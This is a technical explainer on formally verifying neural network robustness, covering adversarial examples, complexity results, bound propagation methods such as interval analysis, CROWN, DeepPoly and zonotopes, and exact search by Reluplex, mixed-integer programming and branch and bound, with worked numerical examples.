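# Formal verification of neural network robustness and the hardness of interval universal approximation

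## What a robustness proof has to show

Formal verification of neural network robustness is the attempt to prove, for a given network and input, that no small change to the input alters the network's answer. For example, if a car's image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign, engineers want a guarantee that slightly different pixel values will not turn the label into "speed limit". A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. Interval analysis, one of the fastest methods available to verifiers, computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in the network. The interval universal approximation theorem guarantees that networks with nearly exact interval bounds always exist, but hardness results imply that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can decide robustness for every network.

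### Classifiers and margins

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes each layer as f(Ax + b), where x is the layer's input vector, A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases, and f is an activation function. The function Ax + b is affine, and composing affine functions gives another affine function, so without f the network could compute only affine functions. Much verification research concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

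Three ReLU neurons are enough to compute the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms together equal x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ whenever x₁ is larger. Bollig compares this network with one of the same shape but less tidy weights. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Each output is close to the larger input, but three outputs don't show how large the error can be on other inputs, and networks used in practice can have millions of weights.

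A classifier's prediction is correct when its margin is positive. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the scores are 2.1, 5.0 and 4.4 and the second class is correct, the margin is 0.6.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a standard optimisation routine to approximate the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong class. They succeeded on every sample and every network they tried, usually with changes that are hard to see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Optimised changes with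 a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they behave largely linearly. If a score is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each change is tiny, but the effects add up over an image's hundreds or thousands of pixels.

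Adversarial examples remain a problem after a decade of work. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

### The property to prove

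A proof needs an exact definition of "small change". The ε-ball around an input x contains every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i. The largest of these differences is the distance between x and x′ in the maximum norm. A ball in this norm is a box, because each coordinate varies within its own interval, independently of the others. Bollig instead defines robustness with the Manhattan distance, which adds these differences. The box suits methods that bound one coordinate at a time, and *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) uses it.

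With m(x′) for the margin at x′, the property is:

for every x′ in the ε-ball around x, m(x′) > 0

The margin is continuous and the box is closed and bounded, so the margin has a smallest value on the box. The property holds exactly when that value is positive. A verifier can establish this by proving any lower bound above zero, without finding the smallest value itself.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, define robustness slightly differently, requiring the predicted class everywhere in the ball to equal the predicted class at x. For an input that the network classifies correctly, this definition agrees with the margin version, except that the margin version also excludes ties. For an input that the network misclassifies, the margin is negative at x, so the margin version fails, but the network is still robust under Le and Cao's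 definition if it gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

### Why testing cannot establish it

An attack searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the ε-ball that the network assigns to a different class. A common attack starts at a random point in the ball and takes steps that increase the network's error, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Practitioners often repeat this from several starting points because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness". More starts help, but infinitely many points remain unchecked. Exhaustive testing is infeasible even if it covers only images with 8-bit colour values. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible settings, so there can be about 10^3,780 images to check.

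A counterexample can also be very well hidden. Take a single input between 0 and 1, a small width w, a position a inside the range, and a network with the margin

m(x) = 1 − (2/w) · [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)]

The bracket is zero except for a triangular bump of height w between a and a + 2w. The margin is 1 outside the bump, dips to −1 at its top, and is negative on an interval of length w. If w is one millionth, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 random test points all miss that interval. Following the slope doesn't help find it, because the slope is zero outside the bump.

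Salvatore and colleagues point out that the share of test images on which attacks fail is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because someone may find a stronger attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at a stated ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, as long as the verifier never certifies an input that isn't robust.

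### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses a weaker notion of completeness, in which the verifier only has to declare every true property proved, so a program that always answers "proved" counts as complete.

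A useful verifier returns one of three results: proved, counterexample found, or unknown. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete, because incomplete methods can be much faster. Mirman and colleagues show a small network that is robust on three intervals, although interval analysis cannot prove it. An "unknown" result comes from loose bounds or a time limit, and is not evidence that the network lacks robustness.

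*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules for the annual verifier competition. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers take the counterexample from the tool that reports a violation and run the network on it. They have no such check for a claim that no counterexample exists, because no single run of the network can confirm it.

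### Counterexamples, proofs, NP and coNP

Complexity theory describes this asymmetry precisely. It studies how the time needed to answer a yes-or-no question grows with the length of the question's description. P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps below a fixed power of that length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the evidence is hard to find. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such evidence. A standard NP question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true, and that choice is the evidence for a "yes".

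A reduction is a fast translation of each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Similarly, a problem is coNP-complete if it is in coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it.

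For a ReLU network, deciding whether the ε-ball contains an input with a margin of zero or less is in NP. The evidence can be a list of which neurons are switched on, together with the rival class. Given the list, each ReLU acts as either the identity or zero, so the whole network becomes affine and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a matching counterexample exists. Deciding whether the margin is positive throughout the ball is the same problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so it is in coNP. Bollig considers a broader family of problems, in which the inputs and outputs of a ReLU network must meet given linear conditions, and proves that deciding whether some do is NP-complete and deciding whether none do is coNP-complete.

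Writers often confuse the complexity of finding a counterexample with that of proving robustness. Mirman and colleagues call complete verification NP-hard, and *No Soundness in the Real World* lists being "NP-complete" among the drawbacks of a group of verification methods. Both cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) note in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that this result concerns finding bugs, not verification. The distinction makes little difference to running time, since an algorithm that always answers one question also answers the other, but it matters for evidence. A counterexample is short and easy to check. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no proof format can provide short, quickly checkable evidence for every true statement in a coNP-complete family.

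### The classical universal approximation theorem

These questions concern a network that already exists. Another question is whether a suitable network exists at all, and a theorem that Wang and colleagues credit to work by Hornik and colleagues and by Cybenko in 1989 gives part of the answer. For every continuous function g on a closed and bounded region, and every tolerance δ > 0, some neural network with one hidden layer and a suitable activation stays within δ of g throughout the region. Roughly, each neuron can approximate a step, and enough small steps can approximate any continuous function. So if an ideal classifier has a margin above δ throughout a ball, some network approximates that margin closely enough to be positive there too. Such a network is robust, but the theorem doesn't show how to prove it. The theorem guarantees that the network's values are close to those of g, but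 not that a verifier can quickly compute tight bounds on them over a box. Those bounds can be much looser for one network than for another that computes the same function.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate, meaning a proof of robustness at one input, holds only within the ball of radius ε around that input. No classifier that uses more than one class can be robust at every input, because inputs on either side of a boundary between classes can be less than ε apart. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a global form of robustness that avoids this problem by letting the classifier abstain near the boundary.

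Results at some inputs may also predict results at others poorly. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, all to an accuracy of about 99.5%, and ran a leading verifier on 100 test images for each. At ε = 0.007, the share of images with a certificate averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. When they split the images in half, the networks' certified shares on the two halves had correlations of at least 0.966 on MNIST, but as low as 0.311 on photographs of the surface of Mars. Ten networks of one architecture per dataset is a small sample, but it is enough to show that networks with nearly equal accuracy can have very different certified shares.

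Other kinds of change mostly fall outside the ball. Shifting a picture by one pixel or turning it slightly can change many pixel values by much more than ε, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Cullen and colleagues warn that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover such changes.

A certificate also doesn't show that the predicted class is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same class can be certified on every input, and Cullen and colleagues use a similar example to make this point. They add that an image an attacker has already altered can also be certified, for the wrong class. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct predictions on labelled test inputs, but those labels aren't available for the inputs a system receives in use.

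If ε is large, the true label may change inside the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a model with 87% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.4. They altered digits within that distance to try to make people read them as different digits. The model's labels matched people's labels on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The proofs were valid, but the ball was too large for one label to be correct throughout it.

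Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found a related mismatch in networks trained against attacks but not certified. They generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four such networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each network matched the human choices about half the time. The average had to be one half, because exactly one network in each pair could agree with a person, so this result shows only that none of the four matched people much better or worse than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

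## Proofs by propagating bounds through a network

A verifier can prove robustness by finding a positive lower bound on the margin over the whole ε-ball. Bound propagation computes such a bound from the network's weights, without running the network on individual inputs. The methods differ in how much they record about each neuron, and a network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show the differences. Let its margin be

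g(x) = 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), for x in [−1, 1]

The interval [−1, 1] is the ε-ball around 0 with ε = 1. The margin equals 0.4 for negative x, rises to 0.9 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0.4 at x = 1. Its smallest value is 0.4, so the network is robust at 0.

### Abstract interpretation

A network f maps a set S of inputs to a set f(S) of outputs. For a network of realistic size, f(S) can't be computed exactly in reasonable time. Abstract interpretation, a framework that Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs, replaces f(S) with a simpler set that contains it, such as a box. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues applied the framework to neural network robustness in *AI2* (2018).

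The method needs one rule for each operation in the network. The rule takes a shape that contains all the operation's possible inputs and returns one that contains all its possible outputs. Soundness follows by induction. The starting box contains every allowed input, and each rule preserves containment, so the final shape contains every possible output of the network. It may also contain values that the network never produces, which makes the bounds looser but not wrong.

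The induction holds only if every rule is sound, so each new rule needs its own proof. Researchers usually write these proofs by hand, but *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a way to check soundness automatically.

### Interval analysis

The simplest useful shape is a box, which gives each neuron a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Wang and colleagues build networks from five kinds of expression, each with an interval rule:

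| Expression | Interval |
|---|---|
| constant c | [c, c] |
| input xᵢ | [lᵢ, uᵢ], taken from the input box |
| sum of two terms | [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂] |
| c times a term | [min(cl, cu), max(cl, cu)] |
| non-decreasing activation t | [t(l), t(u)] |

The last rule covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh because all three are non-decreasing, so each takes its smallest value on an interval at the left end and its largest at the right end.

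For g, the input x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The second neuron receives 2x − 1, which lies in [−3, 1], so its output also lies in [0, 1]. The margin therefore lies between 0.4 + 0 − 1 = −0.6 and 0.4 + 1 − 0 = 1.4. These bounds are correct because they contain the exact range, [0.4, 0.9], but the lower bound is negative, so they don't prove that the margin is always positive.

Interval analysis is very cheap. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put its cost at about two ordinary runs of the network. They describe each layer's box by a centre μ and a radius r, which are vectors with one entry per neuron. An affine layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

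μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix multiplications, compared with one for an ordinary run. Activation functions need the lower and upper bounds instead, but converting between the two forms costs little.

### Where intervals lose precision

The bound of −0.6 combines ReLU(x) = 0, which needs x ≤ 0, with ReLU(2x − 1) = 1, which needs x = 1, and no input satisfies both conditions. Interval analysis stores only a range for each neuron, so it loses the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. A simpler example is x − x, which is always 0 but gets the interval [−2, 2].

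This problem doesn't arise when each input appears only once in the formula. Wang and colleagues work through a network that applies the sigmoid function σ to x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0.6, 1]. The interval rules give the exact range, [σ(0.3), σ(1.5)], or about [0.57, 0.82]. But ordinary networks send every input to many neurons and combine the results again in every later layer, so the imprecision accumulates. Gowal and colleagues say interval bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks, although training can produce networks with much tighter bounds.

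A verifier can easily avoid part of the loss by subtracting the formulas for the class scores before computing bounds. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies in [0, 1] and the two class scores are 2h + 0.1 and 2h. Their intervals are [0.1, 2.1] and [0, 2], and subtracting these gives a lower bound of −1.9 on the margin. Subtracting the formulas first cancels h and gives a margin of exactly 0.1. Gowal and colleagues do this for the last layer by merging its weights with the comparison between the two classes. With more than two classes, the verifier repeats the calculation for each rival class and needs a positive lower bound every time. To get the same kind of cancellation in earlier layers, it has to carry formulas through the activation functions.

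### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input z to a ReLU neuron lies in [l, u]. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0, and if l ≥ 0, it always outputs z. The output is exactly linear in z in both cases, so only the remaining neurons, which have l < 0 < u and are called unstable, need an approximation.

The graph of an unstable ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). ReLU is convex, so the straight line between the two endpoints lies on or above the graph:

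ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Below the graph, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz

αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive, so it never exceeds the neuron's output. The two extreme choices, 0 and z, together with the upper line, enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle, called the triangle relaxation, is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, so no convex relaxation that treats the output as a function of z alone can be tighter on the same interval.

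A verifier could give all three inequalities for every unstable neuron to a linear programming solver, which would find the smallest margin they allow. This gives good bounds but is slow on large networks. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* why a faster method keeps only one of the two lower lines. If it kept both, a formula containing p neurons with positive coefficients would have 2^p possible combinations of lower lines.

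### Backward substitution

With one upper and one lower line per neuron, a verifier can bound the margin by substitution. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. No replacement can increase the formula's value, so the result is still a lower bound. The formula is now in terms of the inputs to those neurons, which are exact affine functions of the layer before. The verifier repeats the step layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain.

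The result is an affine function c·x + d that lies below the margin everywhere in the ε-ball. Its smallest value has a closed form. With x₀ for the centre of the ball, it is

c·x₀ + d − ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

because the worst input moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient. If the ball uses another norm, a different norm of c replaces the sum. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses this formula for networks that encode data for transmission over noisy channels.

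In the example, ReLU(x) has weight +1, so its lower line αx takes its place. ReLU(2x − 1) has weight −1, so the verifier uses its upper line. With l = −3 and u = 1, that line is (2x − 1 + 3)/4 = (x + 1)/2. Together they give

g(x) ≥ 0.4 + αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.1 + (α − 0.5)x

and the smallest value of the right-hand side on [−1, 1] is −0.1 − |α − 0.5|. With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound is −0.6, no better than interval analysis. With α = 0.5 the two terms in x cancel and the bound rises to −0.1, which is still not enough for a proof.

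Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced this method as CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Singh and colleagues published their version, DeepPoly, a few months later. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) call the two "mathematically identical" in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used verifiers based on abstract interpretation.

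Singh and colleagues illustrate the gain on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers. The second hidden layer starts by adding two ReLU outputs, each between 0 and 2. Adding their intervals gives an upper bound of 4 on the sum, and substituting back to the inputs gives 3, while the true maximum is 2. The two output scores have the intervals [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives a lower bound of −1 on the first score minus the second. Substituting this difference back to the inputs raises the lower bound to 1, which proves that the network chooses the first class for every allowed input.

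The extra precision takes more time to compute. The lines for a neuron depend on its l and u, so the verifier must first bound every hidden neuron, usually by a separate substitution from that neuron back to the inputs. Zhang and colleagues give the total running time as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons each, while interval analysis needs only about mn² operations. In 2018 their program could still handle a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies backward substitution as DeepPoly's main bottleneck and moves it to graphics processors. A verifier can also stop the substitution at an earlier layer and insert that layer's intervals, which is faster but loosens the bound.

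The method also works for curved activation functions, as long as one line can bound the curve from above and another from below. The sigmoid function is convex for negative z and concave for positive z. If [l, u] lies entirely on the concave side, the line between the endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. On the convex side, the line between the endpoints lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the interval contains 0, Zhang and colleagues use lines that pass through one endpoint and are tangent to the curve on the other side of 0. They measured about 20% more computing time than for ReLU networks.

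### Choosing and tuning the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly set α to 0 or 1 for each unstable neuron, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1, so α is 1 if u > −l and 0 if u < −l. In the example, the first neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, so the two areas are equal. DeepPoly then uses 0 and CROWN uses 1, and both get a bound of −0.6. Fast-Lin, an older method, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one by setting α = u/(u − l). Here α is 0.5, which gives a better bound of −0.1.

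On larger networks, however, CROWN did better than Fast-Lin. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest ε at which each method could prove that an image would not be mistaken for one randomly chosen rival class. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the average over 100 test images, excluding misclassified ones, was 0.00134 for Fast-Lin and 0.00169 for CROWN, a gain of 26%. The gain was 21% on an MNIST network with four such layers. The area is therefore a useful guide, but it measures only how loose the relaxation is for one neuron, while the final bound depends on how that neuron's line combines with all the others.

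It is better to choose the slopes by their effect on the final bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats every α as adjustable and improves the lower bound by gradient ascent. The verifier calculates how a small change in each α would affect the bound, then moves each α in the direction that raises it, keeping α between 0 and 1. Every value in that range gives a valid lower line, so the bound is sound whenever the verifier stops. In the example, with α = 0, the linear bound on g is −0.1 − 0.5x, which is smallest at x = 1. Raising α adds a positive multiple of x, which raises the bound there. With α = 1, the bound is smallest at x = −1, and lowering α raises it. From either side, small enough steps lead to α = 0.5.

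For fixed intervals [l, u] on the hidden neurons, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with the full triangles, a result that Xu and colleagues credit to Salman and others. Changing the slopes can also tighten the intervals of neurons in later layers, which shrinks their triangles. Xu and colleagues optimise the slopes and intervals together, so their bounds can be better than those of a linear program whose triangles stay fixed. This can't help with g, because the intervals on its two neurons are already exact. At x = 0, the triangles allow the neurons to output 0 and 0.5, which would give a margin of −0.1, but the second neuron's real output there is 0.

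For the example, the table lists each method's bound at ε = 1 and the radius below which the method proves robustness around x = 0.

| Method | Lower bound on g at ε = 1 | Proves robustness for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Linear bound, α = 0 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Linear bound, α = 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Linear bound, α = u/(u − l) | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Linear bound, best α for each ε | −0.1 | 0.9 |
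| True values | 0.4 | 1.4 |

With α = 1, the linear lower bound is looser than the one from interval analysis, because the line z drops below 0 for negative z and ReLU never does. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the larger one.

### Zonotopes and multi-neuron relaxations

A zonotope is another shape that records how neurons depend on each other. It describes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms e₁, e₂, …, each of which can take any value in [−1, 1]. Zonotopes can be propagated through affine layers exactly, and shared terms can cancel. For an unstable ReLU, a common rule encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new noise term for the distance between them.

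In the example, x is e₁. The rule encloses ReLU(x) in 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂ and ReLU(2x − 1) in 0.125 + 0.5e₁ + 0.375e₃. Subtracting the second from the first cancels e₁, so the margin lies in 0.525 ± 0.625, or [−0.1, 1.15]. The lower bound matches the best linear one. A zonotope cannot represent the triangle exactly because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepZ, a zonotope verifier that handles ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. Singh and colleagues report a verification accuracy of 97% at ε = 0.1 on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, with an average running time of 133 seconds. Ladner and colleagues list zonotopes as a main technique of PyRAT and CORA, which came third and sixth in the regular track of the 2026 verifier competition.

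Intervals, linear bounds, zonotopes of this kind and triangles are all single-neuron relaxations, which approximate each activation as a function of its single input z. A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the inputs and outputs of several neurons in one joint region. For g, the points (x, ReLU(x), ReLU(2x − 1)) form a bent line in three-dimensional space. A linear function has the same minimum on the convex hull of that line as on the line itself, so the joint relaxation gives exactly 0.4 and proves robustness. This works only if the verifier uses the fact that the two neurons receive x and 2x − 1. If it builds the joint region from the separate intervals [−1, 1] and [−3, 1], the region is just the two triangles combined, and the bound stays at −0.1.

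The computation needed for joint regions grows quickly with the number of neurons in the group. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem. It proposes a compromise that still relaxes one neuron at a time, but treats each neuron as a function of all its inputs from the previous layer instead of their weighted sum. In its experiments, a fast algorithm based on this idea proved more than any method limited to triangles could. The idea would not improve the bound on g, because each neuron in g has only one input.

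### What a bound proves

A positive lower bound proves robustness, no matter how loose it is or which slopes the verifier chose, but a negative one leaves the question open. Interval analysis gives g a lower bound of −0.6 on [−1, 1], although g is robust there. It gives the same lower bound for the margin h(x) = 0.4 − ReLU(2x − 1), which is not robust because it falls to −0.6 at x = 1.

Many real cases are left open in this way. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the linear programs exactly for MNIST and CIFAR networks, to see whether better solutions would close the gap between what attacks could break and what fast verifiers could prove. The exact solutions made little difference, both for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained to be robust. Most of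 the gap therefore came from the triangles themselves, or from networks that were vulnerable to stronger attacks, rather than from poor choices of slope.

The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much propagation can prove on its own. One entrant, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples, then tried CROWN with fixed and with optimised slopes, and stopped if the bound was still negative. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties in the regular track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks. α,β-CROWN also starts from optimised linear bounds, but when a bound is negative, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one again, which is enough to prove that g is positive.

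## Proofs by exact search over activation patterns

Bound propagation fails on g at ε = 1 because it replaces each undecided ReLU with a region that contains impossible outputs. An exact method avoids this error by treating the two cases of a ReLU separately.

### Activation patterns

An activation pattern lists which ReLU neurons are active (they output their input z) and which are inactive (they output 0). Fixing the pattern makes the network affine and turns the condition on the sign of each z into a linear inequality. One linear program per rival class therefore finds the smallest margin under that pattern.

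The two neurons of g have four patterns:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(2x − 1) | Inputs | g(x) | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0.4 + x | 0.4 |
| active | active | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1.4 − x | 0.4 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

The smallest margin is 0.4, which proves robustness.

If bound propagation leaves n neurons undecided, at most 2^n patterns remain. With few inputs, most of these are impossible. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches state across a flat surface in the input space, and these surfaces divide the space into cells with one pattern each. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, found the exact maximum of networks with three inputs and 32 neurons by checking at most 8,436 corner points, far fewer than the 2^32 (more than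 four billion) conceivable patterns. But if a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2^n patterns can occur. Every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case, so its speed in practice depends on how many patterns it can skip.

### Satisfiability-based search

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treats verification as a search for a counterexample. A counterexample must satisfy the network's linear equations, its ReLU constraints, the bounds of the ε-ball and the condition that the margin is zero or less. If no values satisfy all of these, the network is robust.

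Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Simplex keeps values for all variables that satisfy the linear equations, and adjusts variables that lie outside their bounds. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its input z and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from ReLU(z). Once all bounds hold, it picks a neuron where they still differ, changes one of its two variables to make them match, and repairs any bounds that this breaks. It splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only after correcting it this way five times.

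Suppose the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the question is whether some x in [0, 1] gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with all variables at 0. It raises the output to 0.5, which forces the first neuron's output to 0.5. That neuron's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too. The linear equations then require x = 0.5 and an input of −0.5 to the second neuron. Every constraint now holds, and the search ends without a split.

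Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, so there are about 2 × 10^90 possible activation patterns. One property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, using about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons tightened the bounds enough to determine whether each remaining neuron was active.

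Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how its search has changed. At each step, the current version minimises the sum of the violations of all ReLU constraints, and a sum of zero means that it has found a counterexample. If it needs to split, it chooses the neuron with the largest estimated effect on this sum. It also runs DeepPoly after every split, so the search can use the linear bounds from propagation.

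### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode an undecided neuron with input z in [l, u] and output y by adding a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and a general-purpose solver can look for a counterexample or prove that none exists.

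Such a solver starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the constraints gives the triangle relaxation of each neuron. If the relaxed problem's solution has fractional values of a, the solver solves the problem again with one of them set to 0 and with it set to 1. Tight values of l and u make the triangles smaller, so the solver has to branch less. They also remove some binary variables, because a neuron with l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 doesn't need one.

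Tight bounds can greatly reduce the search. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues' solver explored an average of 1.9 subproblems per image and took 0.08 seconds, not counting the time to compute the bounds. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the averages rose to 1,279 subproblems and 133 seconds. To save time, they compute bounds with interval analysis first and use linear programs only for neurons that remain undecided.

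The number of undecided neurons predicts running time much better than network size does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks that had the same architecture, with 4,804 neurons each, but were trained differently. One averaged 121 undecided neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

Exact search can also find misclassified inputs that attacks miss. For a network trained for ε = 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether the ball around each MNIST test image contained a misclassified input. It did for 49.0% of the images, but a strong attack had found such inputs for only 39.2%.

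### Branch and bound, step by step

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2019) showed that Reluplex and several other exact verifiers are versions of one algorithm, branch and bound. The algorithm keeps a list of subproblems, which starts with only the whole ε-ball.

1. **Bound.** The verifier takes a subproblem and computes a lower bound on its margin.
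2. **Choose.** If the bound is not positive, the verifier picks an undecided neuron.
3. **Split.** It makes two copies of the subproblem, one for each state of that neuron.
4. **Constrain.** It adds z ≥ 0 to one copy and z ≤ 0 to the other, and makes the neuron linear in both.
5. **Prune.** It bounds both copies and discards any with a positive bound, since these cannot contain a counterexample. The others go back on the list.
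6. **Stop.** An empty list proves robustness. The verifier also runs the network on promising inputs along the way, and stops if one of them is a counterexample.

Before any split, the best linear bound for g is −0.1. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of 2x − 1. In the inactive half, x ≤ 0.5 and g(x) = 0.4 + ReLU(x). Bounding the remaining ReLU below by the line 0 gives a bound of 0.4. In the active half, x ≥ 0.5, so both neurons are active and g(x) = 1.4 − x, which is at least 0.4. The verifier prunes both halves, which completes the proof.

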